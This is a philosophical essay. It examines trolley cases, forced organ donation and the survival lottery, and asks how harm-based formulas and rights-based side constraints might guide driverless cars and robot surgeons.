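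Foot had once found the arguments for this doctrine conclusive, but she came to believe that its appeal rested on a different distinction, between what we do and what we merely allow. She illustrated the difference with a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but only by releasing lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Making the gas still seems wrong, even though his death would be a side effect that helps no one. The doctrine also depends on how narrowly people describe what they intend. Foot imagined cave explorers who dynamite a fat man stuck in the exit and then say they only wanted to blow him into small pieces. A surgeon could just as sincerely say that he wanted only the organs, not the patient's death.

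### Killing and letting die

Foot's own explanation was that our duties not to injure people (negative duties) are stricter than our duties to help them (positive duties). The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The surgeon has a negative duty not to kill the visitor and only a positive duty to help his five patients, so he must not operate. In a drug shortage like the one in Taurek's example, the choice involves only positive duties, and Foot thought the doctor should save the five. She left open whether a large enough number of lives could ever justify killing someone.

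Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, tested this explanation with a case in which the driver has fainted. A bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley (tram) onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. Foot's explanation therefore seems to imply that he may not throw the switch, but Thomson thought he may.

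Thomson also found a problem in a variant of the hospital case. Suppose the five patients need organs because the surgeon carelessly gave them the wrong chemical. If they die, he will have killed them, so he seems to be choosing between killing five and killing one, like the tram driver. Yet he still may not cut up the visitor. Thomson suggested that what matters is what a person would be doing now. The driver would be driving into five people, whereas the surgeon has already done what may kill his patients. A hospital robot that had mixed up five prescriptions would be in the surgeon's position, and it too would not be allowed to kill someone for organs to save its patients.

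### Using a person

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, which is how the surgeon seems to treat the visitor. Thomson considered testing for this by asking whether the plan would still work if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The surgeon would have no organs without the visitor, but the bystander could still save the five if the workman were gone from the side track.

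Thomson then imagined that the side track loops back towards the five. The workman on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley, but without him it would continue round the loop and kill them. The bystander now needs the workman just as the surgeon needs the visitor. Thomson couldn't believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference, although she knew some people felt more uncomfortable about this version. If she is right, it can be permissible to use someone in this way. Foot's gas case shows that killing can be wrong even when it uses nobody.

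A driving example in Basl and Behrends's *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* makes the test look even weaker. An empty driverless car is out of control and will hit five pedestrians unless another car, with one passenger inside, drives into it. The second car would stop the empty one just as well without its passenger. Yet driving her into a collision to save strangers seems much closer to forced organ donation than to throwing a switch.

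### Redirecting a threat

Thomson argued in 1985 that the bystander may turn the vehicle because he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one person instead. She called this a "distributive exemption" from the general ban on killing one person to save five. The exemption doesn't cover the surgeon, because he becomes a new danger to the visitor instead of redirecting the organ failure that threatens his patients.

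Two more hospital cases show how the exemption works. In one, lethal fumes from the building next door are drifting towards a room with five patients, and someone can deflect them into a room with one. Thomson thought this was permissible. In the other, a ceiling is about to fall on the five, and the pump that would hold it up releases lethal fumes into the sixth patient's room. She thought it was plainly wrong to start the pump. In both cases, acting saves five people and kills one with fumes, so the exemption depends on what was threatening the five.

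The second condition is that the means of redirecting the threat must not infringe an important right of the one person. Otherwise, the exemption would allow someone to push a fat man off a footbridge to stop a trolley with his body, since the trolley would then threaten him instead of the five. Pushing him infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley doesn't in itself infringe anyone's rights. Thomson was prepared to ignore trivial infringements, such as borrowing the workman's nail file to work the switch. The condition also plausibly rules out steering the passenger in the second car into the path of the empty one, since that is a lot like pushing her off a bridge.

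This account matches most people's judgments about the two main cases. In the brake-failure case, the car is already about to hit five pedestrians, and turning it makes the same danger threaten one. But Thomson admitted that she wasn't sure why such an exemption should exist, so the account may describe our judgments better than it justifies them. She also thought that the bystander acts permissibly but still wrongs the workman, because the workman never volunteered his life.

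In one of Thomson's variants, nobody has used the side track for ten years, and the mayor has invited hospital convalescents to picnic there, guaranteeing that no trolley will ever come. Thomson thinks that if the mayor is at the switch, he must not send the trolley towards a picnicker, though to her surprise some people disagreed. A pavement is similar, since a city that builds one leads people to expect that vehicles will stay off it. The city would therefore have a special reason not to let its driverless buses mount the pavement.

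### Thomson's change of mind

In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson concluded that the bystander may not throw the switch after all. She gave him a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. As Oxford University Press summarises the argument, it would be admirable for him to give his life, but morality doesn't require it. If he kills the workman instead, he makes somebody else bear the loss for his good deed, which isn't acceptable. It is no more acceptable when he can't sacrifice himself, so he may not turn the trolley in the original case either. A driver who will kill somebody whatever he does is in a different position, so Foot's explanation would be right.

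Both *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2023) and *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argue that Thomson's new view is mistaken. One weak point is that it draws a conclusion about what the bystander may do to others from what he would refuse to do to himself. A man might be unwilling to kill himself for five strangers and still accept that a stranger at the switch may turn the trolley towards him. His unwillingness shows that we can't demand the sacrifice from him, but it doesn't show that the five must be left to die.

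The brake-failure case also allows for self-sacrifice, since hitting the wall would kill the car's own passengers. Passengers who insisted on a car that would never steer into the wall would be doing what Thomson criticised, making a stranger bear a harm that they refused to bear themselves. The software seems closer to Foot's driver, since it is already steering a car that will kill someone on any course. On Foot's principle, it should do the least injury, which means mounting the pavement. Thomson's change of mind is more relevant to a machine outside the vehicle, such as a traffic-control system that could divert somebody else's runaway lorry.

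### Involved and uninvolved people

Foot remarked in passing that it may matter whether the victim was "uninvolved in the threatened disaster". On this basis, Hübner and White (2018) argued in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a driverless car should not drive into a pedestrian on the pavement or a customer in a roadside café, even if doing so would reduce the number of deaths. It should still minimise harm among the people already involved in the accident.

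They offer two meanings of "uninvolved" without choosing between them. In the first, a person is uninvolved if he would be unaffected if nobody acted. He then has a negative right against being killed, while the people in danger have only a positive right to be saved. In the second, it depends on the person's situation, such as whether he could legitimately expect to be safe, whether he chose to enter traffic, and whether he benefits from driverless cars. This meaning comes from a 1976 paper in which Thomson explained the cases by people's differing claims. In her example, the five workmen had been aware of the risk and earned extra pay for it, while the picnicker had the mayor's guarantee. (She later wrote that she had been "blundering around in the dark" in that paper.)

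Hübner and White's two meanings of "involved" can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a car is about to crash into five people in a café and could swerve into a motorcyclist in the next lane. In the first sense, the motorcyclist is uninvolved because he would be safe if the car stayed on course, so the car may not swerve. In the second sense, he is involved because he chose to enter traffic and the people in the café didn't, so the car should swerve.

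The two meanings also give different answers in the trolley case. Under the first, the bystander may not throw the switch, because the workman on the side track would be safe if nobody acted. Thomson also concluded in 2008 that the bystander may not throw it. Under the second, if all six workmen accepted the same risks, they have equal claims and the bystander may save the five. Designers who adopt the first meaning because it protects people on pavements should therefore be prepared to condemn turning the trolley too.

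Hübner and White concede that Foot might reject their use of her distinction, because she thought the tram driver faced only negative duties. They reply that whoever designs the algorithm is arguably more like Thomson's bystander than a driver. The comparison seems doubtful, since the designer's company built the car and put it on the road, whereas the bystander happened to be walking past. The second meaning doesn't depend on this reply, because a pedestrian's reasonable expectation of safety is the same whoever is driving.

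### Taking a patient off a ventilator

Suppose a hospital is running short of oxygen, and one patient on a ventilator needs as much as five new patients combined. He will recover if the doctors leave him on it and die if they give his oxygen to the others. This case falls somewhere between triage and forced organ donation. Unlike a patient whom rescuers pass over in triage, he is already receiving treatment that will save him, but unlike a forced donor, he has no body part that the doctors need.

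Foot distinguished between allowing something to happen by failing to prevent it and allowing it by removing an obstacle, as when someone pulls out a plug and lets water flow. Switching off a ventilator, a case she didn't discuss, removes an obstacle that keeps the patient's illness from killing him. This might count as letting him die if the doctors who provided the machine do it, but it is surely killing if a nephew who wants his inheritance sneaks in and does it.

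In a reply printed after Foot's essay, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a life-saving machine that needs three people to operate it, all of whom could go and help several other patients. She thought they would wrong no one whether they stayed or left. If they left, they would seem merely to be withdrawing their help. If the machine ran by itself and a doctor switched it off to free the oxygen for the other patients, the doctor would seem to be doing something more serious. It would be odd if a patient's rights depended on whether the machine needed operators, although the difference between withdrawing treatment and not starting it matters in the debate over German law on triage.

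| Explanation | Forced organ donation | Car mounts the pavement | Withdrawing the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing is worse than letting die | Forbids | Allows, since the car will kill someone anyway | Forbids only if withdrawal is killing |
| We may not use a person | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| We may redirect a threat but not create one | Forbids | Allows, unless someone promised the person safety | Forbids only if withdrawal is killing |
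| We may not harm people who would be safe if nobody acted | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| We may not harm people with stronger claims | Forbids | Forbids | Depends on what the hospital promised |

Thomson's exemption doesn't help the doctors, because the lung disease of the five never threatens the man on the ventilator. If withdrawal is killing, the doctors need another justification, and ownership is a more promising one. According to Hübner and White, Thomson's 1976 paper used property rights to explain why the surgeon may not distribute the visitor's organs. The oxygen belongs to the hospital, so the doctors would be taking back something they had lent, whereas the surgeon would be taking something that was never his. That makes withdrawal easier to defend than forced organ donation, especially if the hospital had told the patient that it might have to reallocate the oxygen. If it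 had promised him the ventilator until he recovered, he would have much the same complaint as the mayor's picnicker.

### Could a utilitarian spare the visitor?

Utilitarians can object to forced organ donation without using any of these distinctions. Their most familiar argument, which *The Rights Objection* develops, is that frightened patients would lose trust in doctors and avoid them, and more than five might die as a result.

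To test this reply, suppose the surgeon kills in secret, and that discovery would eventually cause 2,000 deaths among people who stopped seeing doctors. The operation saves a net four lives, so it does more expected harm than good if the chance of discovery is above 1 in 500. A real surgeon who has to deceive the nurses, the mortuary and the visitor's family couldn't be confident that the chance was lower. A utilitarian who judges acts by their expected results can therefore condemn the operation as reckless, even if nobody ever finds out.

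But the trust reply objects to the killing because of the risk to future patients, not because of what the surgeon does to the visitor. If he were certain to keep the killing secret, the objection would disappear. A robot surgeon's program would be harder to keep secret than a single operation, because it would run in many hospitals and investigators could inspect it. The reply is therefore stronger against a robot surgeon than against a human one, but it still depends on the consequences of being caught.

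Another reply is that strict rules against killing do more good than judging each case on its merits. A hospital whose staff never kill patients for their organs will save more lives in the long run than one whose staff sometimes would. But it is hard to explain why a surgeon should follow the rule if he knows that breaking it once would save four lives. If the rule matters only because of its results, its usual success doesn't seem to be a reason to accept a worse result in this case.

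The best utilitarian answer is that the surgeon doesn't know the killing is justified. Most people who believe they have found a justified murder are wrong, so he should distrust his conclusion even if he can't find a mistake in it. If 100 such surgeons trusted their own judgment and only one was right, he would save four lives on balance, while the other 99 would each kill a patient for nothing. This is a good reason to build a machine that can't make exceptions, especially as its designers can't check each exception before the machine acts.

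*The Rights Objection* also uses this point to cast doubt on the intuition. If we have learned a rule that is right nearly every time, we may still be horrified at breaking it in an imaginary case where it fails. The chapter also suggests that the intuition may reflect a bias towards the status quo, since we easily ignore the five people who die if nobody acts. This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on intuition alone, but it is less troubling for someone who can explain why killing differs from letting die, though the bystander case suggests that this is hard to do.

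Finally, a utilitarian can accept that the surgeon should kill the visitor if all the stipulations hold. They can argue that an impartial, benevolent observer would hope for the five to survive, and that it is hard to see how a moral rule could matter more than that. But we can hope for an outcome without having the right to bring it about. For example, hoping that five poor families come into some money doesn't entitle me to steal it for them.

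### The survival lottery

Much of the fear in the trust reply is that a surgeon might secretly pick anyone. John Harris's *The Survival Lottery* (1975) describes a scheme that removes both the secrecy and the surgeon's choice. Everyone has a number. When two or more dying patients need transplants and no organs are available from natural deaths, a computer draws a suitable donor at random, and doctors kill that person.

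Suppose that 4,000 people a year die for lack of an organ in a country of ten million, and that each donor can save four. A lottery that picked people to be killed for their organs would kill 1,000 and save 4,000. Each person's annual risk of dying, either for lack of an organ or by being picked, would fall from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Singer, in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, granted that refusing to join would at first glance seem imprudent.

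Harris argues on behalf of two patients, Y and Z, who need new organs. He says they are as innocent as A, the healthy person who would die to save them, and have diseased organs only through bad luck. He also argues that if a doctor refuses to treat a patient who then dies, the doctor has killed him. On this view, a society that rejects the lottery kills Y and Z to spare A.

This last claim is too strong, because if refusing someone an organ kills him, nearly everyone with two healthy kidneys has killed somebody. Foot can also agree that Y and Z are innocent and still say that A's right not to be killed is stricter than their right to help. Hübner and White reject the lottery on these grounds.

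The philosopher J. G. Hanink, quoted in a reply by Harris (1978), objected that Y and Z can't have A killed without intending his death, whereas a doctor can fail to save Y and Z without intending their deaths. The difference is real, but Foot's gas case suggests that it isn't the important one, because a lottery that killed people as an unintended side effect would hardly be more acceptable.

A more convincing objection concerns consent. Singer writes about having the option of joining, but Harris's lottery includes everyone. If A had freely joined and accepted other people's organs on those terms, he would have much less to complain about. Someone who would rather take her chances with organ failure can't leave the compulsory scheme, and improving her odds doesn't mean she agreed to it.

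Hübner and White found the same reasoning in a defence of harm-minimising cars. Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that if drivers could choose their own settings, each would have a reason to choose a car that protected its occupants above all else, and everyone would end up less safe. Self-interested people who don't know where they will be in a future accident should therefore want a law that makes every car minimise harm. But anyone could also turn out to be the pedestrian on the pavement or the donor in the lottery, so the argument gives no principled reason to rule out killing either. Hübner and White are right that better odds for everyone aren't a sufficient reason to kill someone, unless we also accept the lottery. The case for harm-minimising cars needs further support, such as the claim that they only redirect an existing danger.

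### Do trolley cases teach anything about machine design?

Some philosophers doubt that any of this helps engineers. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reviews the debate, including a sceptical 2016 paper by Nyholm and Jilles Smids. Like Roff, they objected that trolley cases leave out uncertainty. They added that the cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, whereas people who program cars must answer for the results. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm add that everyone in the standard cases is equally innocent. On a real road, a reckless driver may have caused the danger, and it seems fair for him to bear more of the risk.

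These are good reasons not to apply an answer from a trolley case directly to a car, but thought experiments can include the missing details. Basl and Behrends suggest a switch that has only an 80% chance of working, or a bystander who will be legally liable for his choice. Hübner and White reply that rights and claims are well suited to questions of responsibility, and that a fixed constraint depends less on uncertain predictions than adding up lives does.

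Another objection is that such choices will never arise. Rebecca Davnall argues that when a car in normal working order can't avoid a crash, its best option is always to brake hard in a straight line. She may well be right, but her argument doesn't cover a car whose brakes have failed. Geoff Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which physicists find useful even though no real gas obeys it exactly. He thinks the cases help us work out what we value, whether or not they ever happen.

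Basl and Behrends raise the stronger objection that designers choose how a car will behave across all its journeys. Cars rely on machine learning, and training a system for rare accidents may make it worse at ordinary driving. Suppose that extra training on accidents would save 40 lives in crashes but cause 100 deaths on normal journeys. Designers who want to save as many lives as possible should leave that training out, even if a car then occasionally hits five people when it could have hit one. They would still be following the principle that the trolley case seemed to support, but applying it to the whole design.

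Nyholm now thinks comparing the two is useful as one method among several, if only because the differences show what matters on real roads. Harris is less sympathetic. In 2020, 45 years after proposing his lottery, he objected to the idea of cars "targeting" some people rather than others and argued that society should settle such matters through slow moral and legal deliberation.

Deciding in advance makes a difference, because programmers write the software before anyone is in danger and before anyone knows who the victims will be. But uninvolved people still seem to need protection, even if each faces only a small risk at that point. The survival lottery seems wrong even though a government would also set it up before knowing who would fall ill or whose number would come up.

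In 1996, Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose programmers must decide whether it should always get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it hits pedestrians. Suppose it would save five patients for each pedestrian it killed. Everyone's chances of survival might improve, but the ambulance would kill people whom the patients' illnesses didn't threaten. That doesn't seem any more acceptable just because the programmers decided months earlier, without knowing whom the ambulance would hit.

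## Can the sum be rewritten so that it protects the one?

A rule that counts deaths gives a man killed for his organs the same weight as a patient who dies of heart failure. One way to distinguish the two deaths is to change what goes into the sum. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues propose counting only the harm an action causes. They measure that harm from a default utility, the level of well-being below which a person counts as harmed. In the simplest version, the machine adds up these harms and picks the option with the lowest total.

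### Measuring harm from a default

Let u(o) be how well off a person ends up, u(o′) how well off she would have been under a different action, and d her default utility. If the chosen action, rather than the alternative, caused her outcome, then

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Harm is how far she ends up below the lower of two levels: her default and what the alternative would have given her. If she doesn't end up below that level, the harm is zero. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest harm counts.

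Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where the bill is $100 and customers usually tip 20%, so the waiter's default is $20. A customer with only $5 in her wallet doesn't harm him by leaving all of it, since she could not have given him more. If she leaves only $1, she harms him by the $4 she kept. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more harms nobody, although a rule that maximised the waiter's well-being would require her to leave all $30.

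The same idea is meant to handle forced organ donation. In their version, a healthy man called Billy walks past a hospital where five patients need organs. The default is that Billy and the patients each continue in their current state of health. Harvesting Billy's organs therefore harms him, while leaving him alone harms no one, so the rule spares him. If this works, the result is attractive because the machine still adds up harms and Billy's safety doesn't depend on whether anyone would find out.

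### What are the patients entitled to expect?

The paper states this result without putting numbers into the formula. The following calculation does so, using the paper's definition. Suppose being alive and well is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0. Billy's default is 1, and each patient's default is d, between 0 and 1.

If the surgeon harvests the organs, Billy's harm is 1 and the patients' harm is 0. If she refuses, each patient ends up at 0 but would have been at 1 had she operated, so each suffers a harm of d and the total is 5d. The rule therefore spares Billy only if 5d is less than 1, so d must be below 0.2.

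Under the definition, a surgeon who does nothing is a cause of the patients' deaths. A choice counts as a cause of an outcome if a different choice would have led to a different outcome, and the patients would have lived if she had operated. In the companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) also accept that not acting can be a cause, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. Whether Billy lives therefore depends on the value of d.

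The phrase "current state of health" doesn't settle that value. The patients are ill but alive. If the default is that they stay that way, at a level of, say, 0.5, refusing does 2.5 units of harm and the rule requires killing Billy. The rule spares him only if the default reflects how their disease will progress, rather than their current condition.

Setting d at 0 would protect Billy however many patients there were, but then letting patients die would never count as harming them. If the hospital also had a dead donor's heart that could save one of the five, throwing it away and transplanting it would both score 0. The designer could break ties in favour of saving people, but bruising a bystander would still count as worse than letting all five die. A small positive d avoids this. If d is 0.1, doing nothing scores 0.5, transplanting the heart scores 0.4 and killing Billy scores 1, which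 seems the right order. But if Billy's organs could save eleven people, refusing to kill him would score 1.1 and the rule would require killing him. The rule protects him when his organs could save N patients only if d is below 1/N.

Someone also has to choose the default, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it. They say the choice depends on the context and that reasonable people can disagree about it. In one of their examples, Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs. This doesn't harm Robin, since nothing suggests that he is "entitled to expect golf clubs". If Robin were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received new clubs every season, the same decision would harm him. Similarly, not tipping harms a waiter in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

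Custom is a poor guide to setting the default in the hospital case. As transplants become routine, patients have more reason to expect to survive, so their default rises and Billy's protection weakens. It would be absurd if progress in medicine made it more acceptable to kill him. A better view is that the patients are entitled to treatment and to a fair share of donated organs, but not to Billy's. However, that view concerns which means of saving them are permissible, which a single level of well-being for each patient can't express. A designer who already has a theory of rights can choose a value of d that gives the right answer in a particular case, but the formula doesn't supply the theory.

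The brake-failure case shows the same thing. In its original version, the car can kill five pedestrians by staying in lane, two passengers by hitting the wall, or one person on the pavement. If a person's default is the outcome they are already heading for, the pedestrians' default falls to 0 once the brakes fail, and running them over counts as harming no one. If everyone's default is 1, the harms are five, two and one, so the car mounts the pavement. To turn the car and still spare Billy, the designer has to say that a fatal illness lowers what a person is entitled to expect but an oncoming car doesn't. Foot's distinction could justify this, since the pedestrians have a claim not to be run over and the patients have no claim to Billy's organs, but then Billy's protection comes from her distinction, which the designer has used to set the defaults.

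A designer also can't protect the person on the pavement by raising that person's default above 1, because the formula uses the best available alternative if that is lower. The designer can only lower other people's defaults. For the car to hit the wall, the passengers' default must be below 0.5, so the designer would have to claim that passengers are entitled to expect less than half as much as a pedestrian.

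### When a harm prevents a worse one

The definition also has a technical problem that matters especially in emergencies. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose driver, Bob, would need up to ten seconds to take over. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and is eight seconds from hitting it. It steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob much less badly than hitting the vehicle would have. They score Bob's outcome as 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other vehicle.

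Perhaps surprisingly, steering into the fence harms Bob on their definition. When they test whether an action caused an outcome, they may hold some of the actual facts fixed. Here, they hold fixed the fact that the car didn't hit the other vehicle. Given that fact, Bob would have been unhurt if the car hadn't steered. They need this rule for cases in which a second threat would have caused the harm if the first hadn't. For example, if Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack still harmed him.

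To deal with Bob's case, the companion paper adds the notion of strict harm, which does not count an action as harmful if the alternative would have been even worse. *Quantifying Harm* leaves this condition out for simplicity because Beckers and colleagues think it rarely matters. But emergency systems are meant to prevent something worse. Under their formula, with a default of 1, steering and doing nothing each cause Bob a harm of 0.5. If the fence injury were slightly worse and left him at 0.4, steering would score 0.6 and doing nothing 0.4. A machine minimising this quantity would then let Bob have the worst crash available, so a designer would have to restore the missing condition.

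Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) raise a related objection in *Counterfactual harm*. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The definition implies that the officer harmed him, because he would have survived the rescue if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire. Restoring the condition doesn't help, since the soldier dies either way.

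A simpler test would check only whether the person would have been better off if the machine had acted differently. It gives the sensible answer for both Bob and the soldier, but the wrong one for Batman's heart attack. It is also much faster to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that the time needed for their full definition is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most practical cases to involve few variables, but speed is still a good reason to use the simpler test in a machine that has only seconds to act.

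### A penalty for singling people out

Beckers and colleagues have another way to protect Billy that doesn't require a low default for the patients. They were worried about policies that harm particular groups, as when a new motorway ruins one neighbourhood. The designer lists in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. The machine still sums everyone's harm, but adds a penalty, α, if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average among everyone affected by more than a set margin, β. The list could include every set of five people or fewer, so Billy could be a group by himself.

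Suppose the patients' default is 1, so that the plain sum favours killing Billy, with a total harm of 1 rather than 5. If the surgeon kills him, his harm is 1 and the average among the six people is about 0.17, a gap of 0.83. If she refuses, each patient's harm is 1 and the average is about 0.83, a gap of 0.17. With β at 0.5, only killing Billy incurs the penalty, so the revised sum favours refusing if α is above 4.

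With β at 0.1, both options incur the penalty, because the five patients are a small group too. The machine adds the same α to both totals, so the ranking is the same as under the plain sum. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that this happens whenever every policy disproportionately harms some listed group. It can also happen when the machine counts people whom neither option affects. If it counts everyone in a hospital of 1,000, the gaps become 0.999 and 0.995, both far above 0.5, so both options incur the penalty and Billy dies.

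In the brake-failure case, everyone's default is 1 and there are eight people to count.

| Option | Total harm | Gap between the victims' average and everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 5 | 0.375 |
| Hit the wall | 2 | 0.75 |
| Mount the pavement | 1 | 0.875 |

If β is below 0.375, every option incurs the penalty and the car mounts the pavement, just as it would under the plain sum. If β is between 0.375 and 0.75, only staying in lane avoids the penalty, so a large penalty makes the car kill all five pedestrians. If β is between 0.75 and 0.875, only the pavement incurs the penalty, and any α above 1 sends the car into the wall. If β is above 0.875, no option incurs the penalty.

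This penalty works badly in an emergency. When every harm is a death, the gap is the share of people who survive, so killing more people makes an option look fairer. The penalty makes more sense for the motorway, where planners can spread the burden or compensate those who bear it. The car can't do either, and it may be unclear how many people it should count.

The designer could instead list only people who are not already in danger. With a low enough β, the penalty would then apply to the pavement but not to the other options. In the hospital, it would protect Billy but not the patients. That would be an improvement, but it comes from the designer's choice of whom to list, which in effect determines who has a right. α then sets the size of the penalty for violating that right.

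### Making harm cost more than benefit

Richens and colleagues keep the benefits in the calculation but give harms extra weight. They start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% alive, but doctors prefer the one that kills nobody. A rule based only on how many patients survive can't explain this preference.

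They count a patient as harmed if she would have been better off under a default action, in this case no treatment. The safer treatment then harms nobody, while the riskier one harms 10% of patients, who die from it but would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options with each other, so the safer treatment harms a patient if she dies on it but the other would have cured her. By their count, the safer treatment harms 16% of patients and the riskier one 20%.

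The decision rule is to maximise

V = U − λ × h

where U is expected utility, h is expected harm compared with the default action, and λ (lambda) is the machine's harm aversion. If λ is 0, the machine simply maximises utility. If λ is 4, it will cause one extra unit of harm only if this brings at least five extra units of benefit.

Richens and colleagues define the rule for one person, but it extends easily to the hospital if we add up utility and harm across everyone. Suppose that killing Billy would save N patients and that the default action is to leave him alone. Killing him leaves N people alive and harms one, so it scores N − λ. Leaving him alone keeps one person alive and harms nobody, so it scores 1. The rule forbids the killing only if λ is greater than N − 1.

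With five patients, any λ above 4 protects Billy. But enough patients will outweigh any finite λ. When Richens and colleagues applied the rule to doses of an antipsychotic drug, they tried values up to 100, which reduced the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A surgeon using a λ of 100 would refuse to kill Billy to save 100 patients or fewer, would be indifferent at 101, and would kill him to save 102. Some people might accept such a limit, as threshold deontologists do, but they would probably want a better reason for the number than its use in a drug-dosing study.

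Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This would be a serious problem for a rule that only minimised harm, and their own proposal has the same problem if the patients' default is 0. The problem is less serious here because untreated patients who die still reduce U. In the disease example, the riskier treatment scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the riskier treatment ranks higher under the rule when λ is less than 3.

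The choice of default action still matters a lot. Richens and colleagues don't give a general method for choosing it, but their examples often tie it to duty. A passer-by with no duty of care doesn't harm a patient by leaving him untreated, but a doctor who ignores clinical guidelines may, because her default is the treatment she should have given. If a hospital's guidelines required surgeons to take organs from healthy visitors, doing so could become the default. Killing Billy would then not count as harm, and refusing to kill him would count as harming five people.

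A machine that changes its default from one comparison to the next can also move step by step to an option that leaves most people worse off than where it started. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented example with three options for latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. This can happen because the comparisons count how many people lose, but not how much they lose. The rule U − λh avoids the problem because it weighs the size of each loss and, with a fixed default, gives each option a single score.

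In the brake-failure case, suppose the default action is to stay in lane. Staying leaves three of the eight people alive and harms nobody compared with the default, so it scores 3. Hitting the wall scores 6 − 2λ, and mounting the pavement scores 7 − λ. The car mounts the pavement if λ is below 4 and stays in lane, killing five, if λ is above 4. The hospital case has the same threshold, so no value of λ makes the machine both turn the car onto the pavement and spare Billy. If λ is exactly 4, there is a tie in both cases.

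The result changes if the default action is to hit the wall, perhaps because the people who use a dangerous machine should bear its risks. Mounting the pavement still scores 7 − λ, but hitting the wall now scores 6 and staying in lane scores 3 − 5λ. Any λ above 1 makes the car hit the wall, and a λ above 4 also spares Billy. A designer could defend both outcomes, but only by first deciding that the passengers should bear the danger.

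## Can rights be fixed as limits, with the adding-up done inside them?

Each repair in the last section protected Billy, the healthy man in the hospital case, as part of the sum, so enough patients or an unlucky choice of default could still override that protection. Nozick's side constraints instead limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even when the goal is to protect rights.

Nozick contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", which treats violations of rights as one more bad thing to minimise. In Foot's example, a judge can stop rioters from murdering five hostages only by having an innocent man executed. A judge who minimised violations would order the execution, since it violates one person's rights and prevents the violation of five people's. A side constraint forbids the execution because it governs what the judge himself does, whatever the rioters do.

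The University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019) raises the obvious objection that anyone who cares about a right should also care how often people violate it. According to Essential Scholars (2022), Nozick's constraints protect each person's capacity to shape their life by their own plan, which he thought gave that life meaning. This may explain why rights matter, but the hostages have plans too, so it's hard to see why the judge shouldn't count them.

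A more practical argument for fixing rights as limits is that it makes machines harder to coerce. If a machine would kill one person to prevent five murders, anyone could make it kill by credibly threatening five murders. If it would never kill for that reason, nobody would have a reason to make the threat.

### Filtering before adding

A designer can combine side constraints with an aggregative rule by adding a filter to the expected-harm procedure. The machine lists the available actions, removes any that would violate someone's rights, and compares the total expected harm of those that remain.

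In the earlier version of the hospital case, where a dead donor's heart is available, the filter rules out killing Billy, and transplanting the heart then scores higher than throwing it away. Billy would be just as safe if his organs could save a thousand people, which was not true under any fixed level of harm aversion.

The rule can also treat the road and the hospital differently. If it only forbids using people as a means, it spares Billy but may still send the car onto the pavement. If it also includes the earlier constraint against endangering uninvolved people, it sends the car into the wall.

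The filter is easy to write in some programming languages. Dyoub and colleagues describe answer set programming, in which a constraint is a list of conditions that can't all be true in the same solution. A designer could list "the robot removes X's organs", "X is alive" and "X has not consented", and the program would never return a plan that met all three. But that constraint only bans a harm the designer has already thought of, so a more general filter needs a test for whether a plan uses someone.

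### Could a program tell when it is using someone?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a formal logic that can represent beliefs, obligations and intentions. Their program approves an action only if it meets four conditions:

- No existing rule forbids the action.
- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
- The machine intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
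- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

To check the last condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then tests whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the harm was a means. This test is very similar to Thomson's question about whether a plan would still work if the victim vanished.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two trolley cases, each with two people on the track and a third who might be killed. Only the means condition distinguished the two cases. The program approved switching the trolley to a side track where the third person stood, because the two would survive even if nobody were standing there. It rejected pushing the third person in front of the trolley, because without him nothing would stop it.

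The program was slow for an emergency. Simulating the switch took 1.1 seconds and checking the means condition took another half-second, for a world with three people and 39 formulas. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 22 metres in that time. Computers have become faster since 2017, but real streets are far more complicated than the simulated world.

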